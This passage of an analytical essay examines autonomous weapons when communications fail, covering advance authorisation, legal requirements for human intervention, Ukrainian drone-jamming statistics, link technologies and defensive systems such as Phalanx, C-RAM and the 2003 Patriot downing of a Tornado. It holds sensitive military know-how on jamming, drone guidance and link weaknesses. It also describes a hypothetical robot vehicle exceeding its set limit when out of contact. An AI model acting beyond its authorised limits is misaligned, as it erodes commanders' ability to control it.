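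Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and the choices that arise are seldom the ones anybody discussed. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. Restricting its functions does help, but its constancy is less of an advantage, because the usual trouble in battle is that the order no longer fits the situation. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She does not endorse any particular weapon, but argues that if a state can justify using one without supervision, it should put the justification in a document that others can check.

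In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, the practice in many Western armed forces of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. They would give the machine the commander's intent and let it plan within set bounds, which allows it more freedom than Devitt's lists of permitted actions for a range of scenarios. They also argue that a weapon that depends on constant supervision gives the enemy a communications link to attack.

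They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, ranks concealment above speed, and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it is in a radio dead zone, and takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

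The ambulance exceeded a limit because its link had failed, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success. Most people would probably want it to keep going too. But a gun vehicle built on the same principle might fire outside its permitted arc to serve the commander's wider purpose, and hit its own platoon. Wood's defence of advance authorisation depends on limits that hold when nobody is watching, so the two proposals are hard to combine once the vehicle is armed. Hepworth and colleagues do accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, has no real equivalent with a machine, since a commander can at most have confidence in how it behaves.

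### How much intervention the law requires

*Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland's summary of a 2022 journal article, says that international humanitarian law sets no fixed minimum of human intervention. No humanitarian law treaty mentions autonomous weapons, and states have long tolerated missiles that nobody can steer in flight and unattended mines. But the law places its duties on people, who must remain able in practice to carry them out. McFarland says this requires enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough influence over the weapon to respond as circumstances change.

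Jamming can remove both. McFarland treats this as a problem of managing risk, including the risk of a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop, and does not conclude that it makes every unsupervised attack illegal. A weapon may therefore need little or no intervention if hardly anything is likely to change before it strikes, but a great deal if the scene changes by the minute.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the lawyers Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp set out the less demanding argument that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis before an attack but does not require a human to perform it. Jensen examined the question earlier in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*.

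Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. The rule is that courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available when they made the decision, not on what came to light later. This protects a commander who authorised an attack carefully and was unlucky, but not a soldier who surrendered between the decision and the strike. It should not excuse a commander who knew that the information would soon be out of date.

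### How a decision ages

The main objection to advance authorisation is that the situation keeps changing after the person decides. Civilians return to a house, an enemy squad surrenders, or friendly troops advance into the area where the weapon may fire. Boulanin and colleagues describe the general problem as a growing distance, in time, space and understanding, between the human decision and its consequences.

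Some decisions go out of date sooner than others. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that a bridge or a phone mast may be a lawful target only while it contributes to the enemy's military action. A commander who does not know where or when the weapon will strike may also be unable to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. ICRAC, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, sets a stricter test in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which call for full awareness of the target area when a commander or operator initiates a specific attack. An authorisation given half an hour before the strike could hardly meet that test on a crowded battlefield.

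Wood argues that software can partly address the problem of surrender, because the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and software can recognise gestures such as raised hands and discarded weapons. He adds that the law already requires less of a pilot, who can hardly see which soldiers below are wounded, than of an infantryman in the trench with them. However, a weapon without a communications link cannot be told, as a pilot can, to break off because friendly troops have taken the trench.

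An earlier decision is most likely to remain valid if the weapon's sensors can recognise the target and little else nearby resembles it, the weapon can reach only a limited area, the authorisation expires soon, and few civilians are present or likely to arrive. These conditions reinforce one another because a commander can know more about a small area and fewer people can enter it in a short time. Since 2023, US policy has required limits on both area and time (Scharre, 2023). If the weapon supports infantry, its own side's troops must also stay out of the area or the weapon must be able to recognise them.

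*Decision Age* (2026), a paper on command systems that combine several sensors, suggests testing whether an authorisation is too old by dividing the age of the information by a critical age, after which the information counts as stale. A result below one means the decision is current. If a commander judges that a sighting of a machine-gun crew is good for two minutes, the ratio is 0.5 after one minute and 1.5 after three, by which point a weapon whose authority depended on the ratio would have to stop. The paper notes that an operator's screen may show the same symbol for a sighting two seconds old and one four minutes old. It leaves the difficult part, choosing the limit, to policymakers.

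### A warship at sea and a village

Suppose a crew fires a missile at an enemy warship 100 kilometres away on the open sea and immediately loses contact with it. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile arrives in just under seven minutes. By then, a ship making 30 knots could be six kilometres from its last known position, somewhere within an area of about 120 square kilometres. That area may contain no other vessel, and Wood notes that no one could reasonably mistake a naval combat vessel for a civilian one. The enemy crew could signal surrender by lowering the ship's flag, but is unlikely to do so in those seven minutes. The decision to fire is therefore almost as sound at impact as it was at launch. It would be much less sound in a busy strait, near a friendly or neutral warship of the same class, or with a weapon that kept searching all day.

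Infantry combat in a village comes close to failing every condition. A person can walk 100 metres in little more than a minute, enough to cross a square and enter another house. An order to attack armed men around the church may be right when the commander gives it but become wrong before the weapon fires. That description also fits the commander's own platoon, which is moving towards the church. If the enemy are irregular fighters, they may wear no uniform, and civilians may carry guns too. In such places, Wood would often have the weapon hold its fire until someone commits a hostile act, such as pointing a rifle at soldiers. He concedes that the weapon could easily miss a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by phone.

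Wood offers a counterargument that applies even here. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small autonomous drone that recognises uniforms would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be lawful too, and the commander would be obliged to choose it. In the village, the same reasoning could favour an unsupervised gun vehicle over shelling the whole street. The argument is weaker if the platoon can wait or send someone to look.

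A very narrow authorisation could still work in the village, for example to fire at one particular window for ninety seconds and stop before the platoon reaches the garden wall. With an order that specific, the commander has more or less selected the target and left little to the weapon. The harder cases will probably become more common. Autonomous targeting has so far been suited to places where civilians are mostly absent, but Sari (2026) expects better sensors and AI to spread it to more kinds of targets and places.

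### When contact returns

Many lost links come back, and a person can then take charge again. Jensen and Sharp want states to build "reentry" pathways into autonomous weapons, through which a commander can override them. They give the example of a Soviet officer in the Cold War whose computers reported incoming missiles and rated the data as highly reliable. He declined to pass on the warning because he considered factors the computers' assessment left out, and there were no missiles. Someone who regains contact with a jammed weapon may similarly know something its sensors cannot detect, such as that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago.

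Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate to override these weapons, because armed forces will have bought them for being faster and more accurate than humans. They would encourage commanders to step in when necessary, and penalise a mistaken override only if it was unjustified in the circumstances. They also argue that nobody can hold commanders responsible for an errant weapon they cannot switch off. This is a problem for supporters of advance authorisation, because commanders cannot switch off a weapon whose communications link has failed. Horowitz and Wood would still hold the commander responsible for launching it. A reasonable compromise is to hold commanders responsible for what they could have foreseen at launch, and for what the weapon does once they can communicate with it.

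A commander who regains contact with the weapon must first find out what happened. Under Devitt's scheme the system records its actions and supplies the record when communications resume, but reading it takes time and the weapon may be in the middle of an engagement. The commander in the ambulance story could approve a detour that was already under way, but no commander can take back shots already fired. The weapon's behaviour in the first seconds after reconnecting therefore matters a great deal. If it carries on unless someone stops it, a commander who is still catching up will probably let it continue. If it pauses until someone confirms the order, the commander has to look first, but the platoon loses its covering fire in the meantime. For a gun vehicle close to friendly infantry, pausing seems the better default, because the soldiers' position is the thing most likely to have changed.

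## How often links fail, and whether they can be protected instead

Holding fire and deciding in advance are both ways of coping with a link that has already failed. The alternative is to keep the link working so that a person can keep selecting targets during the fight. Few people defend this position in print as a principle, and it appears mostly in what engineers recommend and what armies buy. Ukraine's National Guard, for example, has moved from radio-controlled drones to drones that trail a cable, which nobody can jam. Cable drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*.

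Whether protection is realistic depends on how often links fail, what it costs to keep them, and how long they have to last.

### A robot tank in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian combat robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. It was designed for operators up to three kilometres away. Russia tried it in combat in Syria, and in April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* both report his figures. Operators lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low-rise buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away.

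The 17 short lapses add up to 17 minutes at most, while the two long ones may have lasted three hours together. Neither account gives the number of missions or hours of operation, so no failure rate can be calculated. "Loss of control" is also vague. The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* takes it to mean that the robot stopped working. The reported findings do not mention enemy jamming. A second article, The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, suggests hills and buildings as a cause, since they block signals to a ground vehicle far more than those to a high-flying drone.

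Anisimov's account is more credible than most statements about new Russian weapons because he worked for the ministry that buys such robots and was reporting failures. An unnamed industry source, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Uran 9*, replied that the vehicle had performed very well in Syria, but added that industry was working to increase the vehicle's range and data bandwidth, which lends some support to Anisimov's account.

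Even with a perfect link, the Uran-9 would have fought poorly. Its cannon suffered six firing delays and one complete failure, and the robot could fire only when stationary. Anisimov listed secure communication channels first among his remedies, but he also included highly autonomous navigation systems. He expected that such robots would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years, and wanted them used only alongside other forces. He seems to have been too pessimistic about static defence, since a Ukrainian gun robot held an intersection for 45 days in 2025. The Uran-9's short control range still matters, however. The operator of the invented gun vehicle sits two kilometres back, and in a built-up area a link like the Uran-9's would not have reached him.

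### What jamming does to drones over Ukraine

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives an unusually detailed public count of how one team's drone sorties ended. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian unit in the Donbas, where he kept statistics and flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. In 43 per cent of sorties the drone hit its target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. About 3 per cent failed because the team's own side switched on jammers without warning, and at least another 3 per cent because of interference from other drones. In around 10 per cent the drone arrived but the warhead did not go off.

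Link failures therefore account for about 37 of every 57 failed sorties. Excluding those 37 leaves 63 of every hundred sorties, of which 43, or 68 per cent, succeeded. A perfect link might have raised the team's success rate from 43 to about 68 per cent, if the jammed sorties would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest.

The 31 per cent may be too high or too low. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where the enemy was almost certainly jamming, which raised the figure. But the count leaves out missions that the team declined because weather, faults or interference made success impossible. Including them gives the success rate per request, which is what matters to soldiers who have asked for a strike. That rate is only 20 to 30 per cent, which implies that some 30 to 50 per cent of requests never led to a flight.

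Other figures are broadly compatible with Jajcay's. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. Front-line operators told her that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same 30 to 50 per cent range for manually flown drones, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. These success rates do not separate failures caused by jamming from those caused by wind, faults or bad flying.

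Jamming units give more dramatic numbers. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps said it suppresses up to 95 per cent of enemy drones. The announcement came on the day honouring Ukraine's electronic warfare specialists, and "up to" may describe the corps' best week on its best sector. Captain Ihor Shutyi, who commands a jamming company in another Ukrainian brigade, described almost the opposite around the middle of 2026, in an article translated as Dragoman's *“Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench EW and Mortars Are Dying Out*. He considers jamming from the trenches finished, because drones make it too dangerous to carry equipment and fresh batteries forward. The larger jammers have moved so far back that they no longer cover the front edge.

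Drones have also become harder to jam. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that pilots now use a much wider range of frequencies and increasingly use digital links that hop between them. Jammers along the front cannot cover the whole range. Her interviewees have first-hand knowledge, but interviews are better evidence of the trend than of how many drones are lost. Failure rates evidently change within months, and Jajcay's count describes an earlier period.

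Video matters more for human control than the steering signal, because a pilot without a picture cannot judge the target. Schwennesen argues in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone force, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides.

### Locking on to a target a person has chosen

Many drones in Ukraine can now finish an attack after losing their link, as earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could. In the systems that CSIS describes, a pilot flies the drone to the target area, finds a target such as a truck in the video, and confirms it. The pilot then flips a switch, and software on the drone tracks the target in the video and steers the drone into it. One widely used system, VGI-9, lets the pilot make small corrections while the link lasts and continues the attack if the link fails. A similar module from the Ukrainian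 company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. Russia's Tyuvik drones also home in by themselves after operators have determined the targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

A person has still chosen the target, because someone looked at this truck and ordered an attack on it, and the software only has to stay on it. Little time also passes between the decision and the strike. Pilots in combat lock on from about a kilometre away on average, a distance that a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers in a minute. Somebody could still walk up to the truck in that minute, and a pilot who has lost the link could not do what the F-15E crew did over Serbia and steer away.

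Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that this guidance raises success rates from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold gain, but that is true only for a starting rate near 20 per cent. A team like Jajcay's, which already hit 43 per cent of the time, would not quite double its rate. The higher range is believable because it lies just above the 68 per cent that his team achieved when its link held. However, it reflects a consensus among users and sellers of the technology rather than a trial of guided and unguided drones against the same targets. A strike on a tank can also count as a hit even if it misses the tank's weakest point.

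Pilots have been less enthusiastic than manufacturers about how AI targeting handles moving targets. The makers of VGI-9 describe strikes on vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was still raw and coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Armed forces have adopted it on a large scale anyway. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its spread to short-range FPV drones from 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026. He thinks AI targeting has largely solved the problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

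The pilot's choice of target becomes less meaningful as the software does more than follow it. A vehicle a kilometre away may appear as a few blurred pixels, so the pilot may be confirming little more than a shape. If a truck passes behind trees, the software might pick up a different one on the other side. Some products also find targets themselves. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit, can detect and lock on to infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, and can be assigned to find and attack targets inside a set zone without communications. A pilot who confirms a target ZIR has found is still selecting it, but one who only draws the zone has launched an autonomous weapon, although the drone and camera may be the same.

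Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two happened. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026. The Hornet is an American-made loitering munition that has a range of over 200 kilometres and can detect, track and engage targets by itself. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but the source did not say how often an operator chose the target first, or how many Hornets hit anything.

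Guidance of this kind makes the link easier to protect, because the link has to work only until the pilot locks on. VGI-9 also has a mode that holds the drone's course and height through a jammed area, so that the pilot can take over again once the drone is past it. Such guidance helps much less with a machine gun that has to keep shifting between targets, because each new target needs a new human decision and therefore a working link.

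### Cable, relay, satellite or a nearby operator

Several methods can keep that link, each with a different weakness. The figures below come mostly from Jajcay and Molloy and are for small drones, except those in the table for the Uran-9.

| Connection | Range | Cost | The operator's exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct radio | up to about 10 km, less near the ground | about $500 a sortie | within reach of enemy drones | jamming, terrain, crowded frequencies |
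| fibre-optic cable | typically 15–25 km in January 2026; later reports of 40–50 km | about twice a similar radio drone in 2025 | can sit further back, and the link gives off no radio signal | snagging, weight, limited supply |
| relay on another drone | extends radio over hills and buildings | a second drone and someone to fly it | can sit further back | loss or jamming of the relay |
| satellite | wherever the service works | a terminal for each weapon, plus the service | can sit far from the front | outages, or a provider that cuts access |
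| operator close by | 300–500 m for the Uran-9 among buildings | little extra equipment | close to the fighting | enemy fire |

Cable is the only option that defeats radio jamming outright. It also works in stairwells, tunnels and basements, where a radio-controlled drone loses its signal at once. Cable has become much cheaper. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that a 500-metre spool cost $1,000 when his company built its first cable drone in 2022. But the spool's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and the drone cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling its cable. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian cable drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

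An unbroken connection does not guarantee a hit either. According to Army Technology, cable drones reportedly miss as much as 80 per cent of the time. If that is right, they do worse than Jajcay's radio drones and far worse than his sorties with a working link. Army Technology gives no basis for the figure, and cable drones may get the more difficult targets. But the figure is consistent with the experience of several pilots Jajcay spoke to, who resisted using cable drones because they are so hard to fly. Cable also creates problems for ground vehicles. One of Molloy's interviewees said that so much discarded fibre lies on the ground around the city of Pokrovsk that it wraps around running gear and can stop a vehicle within 100 metres. A robot that trailed its own cable through an infantry assault could have similar trouble.

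Satellites solve the problem of distance and terrain. Dragoman quotes Shutyi as saying that Ukraine's ground robots now run mainly on Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by SpaceX. Russia also used Starlink to steer its Molniya strike drones until it lost access, which Shutyi says neutralised the threat from those drones. Ukraine depends on the same service, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) shows how vulnerable this makes it. A satellite link therefore protects human command only as long as the company that runs it, and any government that can put pressure on that company, keep it switched on.

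Moving the operator closer is the simplest way to strengthen a signal, but probably also the one that puts the most lives at risk. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that by August 2025 Russian forces were increasingly using drones to systematically locate Ukrainian drone pilots, jammers and command posts. Shutyi says the main way to counter small reconnaissance drones is now to find and destroy their pilots' positions. Armies buy remotely operated weapons largely to keep soldiers out of danger, and bringing operators forward to keep a person in command gives up some of that benefit. An advocate of protected links has to count casualties among those operators as well as the casualties an autonomous weapon might cause.

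Relays let operators stay back, but they are not always available or reliable on a fast-changing battlefield, as CSIS notes. A hovering relay can also become a target, and one relay may carry the links for several weapons, so losing it would cut all of those links at once.

Money explains much of the remaining difference. Jajcay's drones used unencrypted analogue radios, and up to a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies. Better equipment performs better, at least according to its maker. Shield AI, an American company, told CSIS that its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft passed a Ukrainian test against seven powerful jammers in 2024. It then flew about 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The aircraft had navigation software for flying without GPS as well as strong radio links, so it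 is unclear how much the links contributed. The US Marines have chosen two loitering munitions that cost far more than ordinary FPV drones, and Small Wars Journal (2026) warns against judging such choices by price or applying Ukraine's solution everywhere. Part of Ukraine's failure rate results from buying millions of cheap drones, which may still be the right decision for Ukraine.

### Weapons that fly without an operator

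Jamming can also disrupt weapons that have no operator, because many of them navigate by satellite. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that the human link is the weak point that jamming exploits. GMLRS, a guided rocket supplied to Ukraine, needs no contact with anyone after launch. Its share of successful hits fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data given to RUSI researchers and reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming explains only part of this decline, because Russian air defences also shot down many of the rockets.

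Russia's long-range Shahed drones had a similar problem. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites Ukrainian figures that jamming accounted for 45 per cent of them late in 2024. More recently, Ukrainian jammers around Kyiv have blocked Shaheds that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still get through, a Ukrainian adviser says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. A weapon that can navigate and track with its own sensors is less vulnerable to jamming, and it can still attack a target that a person picked before launch or just before lock-on.

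DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a more ambitious approach in its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme. Until then, an uncrewed aircraft that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission. CODE was meant to let a group of aircraft share information, divide up tasks and change their plan with very few messages. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week test series in the Arizona desert with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. After a human commander gave the aircraft objectives, the testers cut off their communications and GPS for long periods. The group searched for and engaged both planned targets and ones that appeared without warning, under threat from simulated air defences.

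In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with as many as 14 virtual ones. DARPA (2019), which later handed the software to the US Navy, reported that they made four runs against virtual targets and achieved their objectives with communications offline and GPS unavailable. The real aircraft were stand-ins with about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to use the software later.

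The trials are good evidence that aircraft can coordinate with little communication, but much weaker evidence about whether they would attack the right targets. DARPA reported success but no error rates, and the virtual missile launcher was in a desert with no civilians nearby. The aircraft also engaged a target that had appeared after contact was lost, which no operator could have chosen, so the test was closer to advance authorisation than to a protected link. The same software could also help keep target selection with a person, because aircraft that need few messages among themselves leave more of a weak link free to send an operator a picture from which to choose the target.

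### From Ukraine to the Pacific

Ukraine's figures come mainly from small drones flying a few tens of kilometres over land. The Indo-Pacific war Horowitz has in mind would involve ships and large aircraft hundreds of kilometres apart. Hills and apartment blocks would not block signals over the open ocean, and two aircraft at 10,000 metres can stay in line of sight up to about 700 kilometres apart. But the cable that has worked so well for Ukraine's National Guard would be far too short, since the longest reported Russian version reaches 65 kilometres. Long-range links would depend heavily on satellites and relay aircraft, and a major power has more ways to attack both than Russia has shown in Ukraine.

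A force could still keep a person in command of many attacks at sea, because how long a weapon needs its link depends on the mission. The missile fired at a distant warship needs its link only until launch. An aircraft sent to spend six hours looking for mobile missile launchers has no target when it takes off. If a person is to select each launcher, the link has to work whenever the aircraft finds one, perhaps in the fifth hour and close to the enemy's jammers.

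## Self-defence when the link is down

A warship's crew can fire back at incoming missiles without a satellite or relay aircraft because the controls are on board. They can do so even though jamming may cut them off from the rest of the fleet. Ship defences are the best-known weapons that already fire without a command for each target, but the case for their autonomy rests on the need for speed and has little to do with lost links.

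Other defensive weapons depend entirely on a link. A remotely operated gun beside a trench may shoot down drones for the soldiers in it while its operator sits several kilometres away. If a jammer cuts the signal, the soldiers are left exposed beside a loaded gun they cannot fire. An uncrewed boat on patrol also loses its operator when the link fails, but an attack on it may endanger nobody. Whether a machine should defend itself is therefore a separate question from whether it should defend people nearby.

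### Firing only at incoming weapons

A common compromise lets machines fire without a human command at missiles, rockets, shells and other objects, but never at people. Versions of it appear on both sides of the debate. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a 2020 paper in which Stop Killer Robots wrote that the Phalanx ship's gun and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". The campaign's reasons were that these systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, that they target munitions, and that a person can override them. The academic model based on Sharkey's scale would allow purely defensive fire at objects if a person can veto it, and the US directive exempts some such defences from its extra senior-level review.

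In 2014 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons in British operations. He exempted a few "defensive anti-materiel systems", such as Phalanx, from the rule that a human finds the target, but a person still had to authorise the weapon's release. At an ICRC expert meeting in 2016, one participant argued that such weapons are not "lethal", because they attack materiel.

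A mortar round cannot surrender or become a civilian object in flight, so the compromise answers much of the moral and legal case for holding fire. It does not answer Scharre's safety argument, because a machine that may fire only at missiles can still mistake an aircraft for one. A remote gun that has lost its link also fails one of the campaign's own tests, since nobody can override it.

The rule has to restrict targets because the guns can be used against people. Phalanx and similar naval guns can also engage small boats, which usually have people in them. Russia's arms export agency advertises one such gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against troops and firing points on shore.

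### Phalanx and the guns that stop rockets

Navies began to automate their close defences after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967. The United States accepted the Phalanx gun into service at the end of the 1970s. Its maker, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that the gun does the work of several systems: it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. In manual mode, the gun recommends a target and an operator fires. In automatic mode, it carries out the whole sequence itself, within limits that people have set. A later version added an infrared camera and control stations so operators can look at a target before the gun engages it.

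The US Army's C-RAM system mounts the same gun on a trailer. A 2022 US Army manual on short-range air defence describes a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. Separate radars detect a mortar round in flight and estimate where it came from and where it will land. The gun's own radar starts tracking the round only if the round threatens the defended area. Loudspeakers and lights warn people in the part of the base where it is likely to land.

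A speaker at the ICRC meeting explained that the system constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and, to avoid hitting them, works out zones in which the gun may fire. Shells that miss destroy themselves in the air. In this account the commander decides when to switch the system on, watches it and can switch it off, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Scharre describes an operator who authorises each shot, which would make it human-in-the-loop. Practice may have differed between bases or over time.

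The speaker knew of no reported harm to civilians in 11 years. This impressive record comes from fixed bases with well-mapped airspace, where the gun was active only for limited periods. Another speaker said Iron Dome had a success rate of almost 90 per cent but had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had weapons with supervised autonomous modes to defend against attacks too fast for a human to respond to.

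### How long a crew has to decide

The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles. A radar 15 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying 3 metres above the sea until it is about 23 kilometres away, and waves and clutter may delay detection further. Suppose that a ship first detects the missile at 20 kilometres and, as in the table, that the crew need ten seconds to confirm the detection and another ten to decide what to do.

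| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 67 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Distance it covers in ten seconds | 3 km | 9 km |
| Time left after confirming and deciding | 47 seconds | 2 seconds |

A person has time to approve a shot at one slow missile, but approving a shot at the fast one leaves only two seconds for the gun to aim, fire and hit. The gun must also hit early enough that the wreckage does not strike the ship. Several missiles at once leave less time for each. If four slow missiles arrive together and each needs its own ten-second decision, the crew spend 40 of their 67 seconds deciding.

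Better communications would not give this crew more time. On land, too, the US Army does not send such decisions up the chain of command, even when its communications work. Its *Army Air and Missile Defense* (2020) says that engagements by C-RAM and by Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles, "cannot wait for authorizations" from higher levels. The army delegates them to the lowest level that the rules of engagement allow.

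A remote gun can also lose its link when the threat is slow enough for a person to handle. A small explosive drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and comes into view at 500 metres takes 30 seconds to reach a gun vehicle. A remote operator with a working link has time to shoot it down, and more time than the ship's crew facing the fast missile. If the vehicle needs autonomy here, it needs it only because of the jamming, and a cable or a relay could remove the need. The long service of Phalanx is therefore weak evidence on whether a remote gun should fire by itself when its link fails.

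### Air-defence crews who lose contact with headquarters

Air-defence units have long had rules for losing contact with their headquarters. The 2022 manual lists three modes of control. In centralised control, a higher headquarters authorises each engagement. In decentralised control, it monitors engagements and steps in only by exception. A unit that has lost voice, data and text contact switches to "autonomous" operations and makes its own decisions under the latest published rules of engagement. "Autonomous" here means that soldiers act without their superiors, which can be confused with the word's other use, for machines that act without soldiers.

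Those rules include a weapons control status, which a senior air-defence commander declares in advance for a particular area and time.

| Status | What the crew may fire at | May they fire at an unidentified aircraft flying past? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | anything they have not positively identified as friendly | yes |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | targets they have identified as hostile under the current rules | no |
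| Weapons hold | attackers, in self-defence, or targets that a higher authority orders them to engage | no |

Self-defence overrides all three. The army's manuals require commanders at every level to take any action necessary to protect their forces and equipment from air or missile attack. The 2005 edition of the US standing rules of engagement, issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also covers other kinds of attack. It gives unit commanders the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force.

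A crew under weapons hold may thus still shoot back, whereas a machine with a strict hold-fire default may not. Scharre's "fail-dangerous" weapon, which may still defend itself, is closer to military practice. But the crew's freedom depends on having people there. A status declared six hours ago can go out of date, like any other advance authorisation, and soldiers can notice when it no longer fits. Their commander can also answer for what they do, since under the 2020 manual commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

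Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, permission to fire in self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on special instructions. Before the link fails, a commander would have to decide whether a drone diving at the soldiers counts as an attack on the gun beside the trench.

### Patriot in 2003

The self-defence rule contributed to the loss of the British Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March (a day earlier than in Scharre's account), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute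 to decide whether to fire.

The crew followed the rules in force. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story.

The British board named eight contributory factors. Patriot's software used a very broad description of an anti-radiation missile, based on missiles from around the world, when it should have focused on those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the aircrew didn't know about. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

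Missing communications equipment also contributed. The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a fuller picture would probably have made them more inclined to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a reply from its identification system. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought the poor connection might have made the codes harder to obtain.

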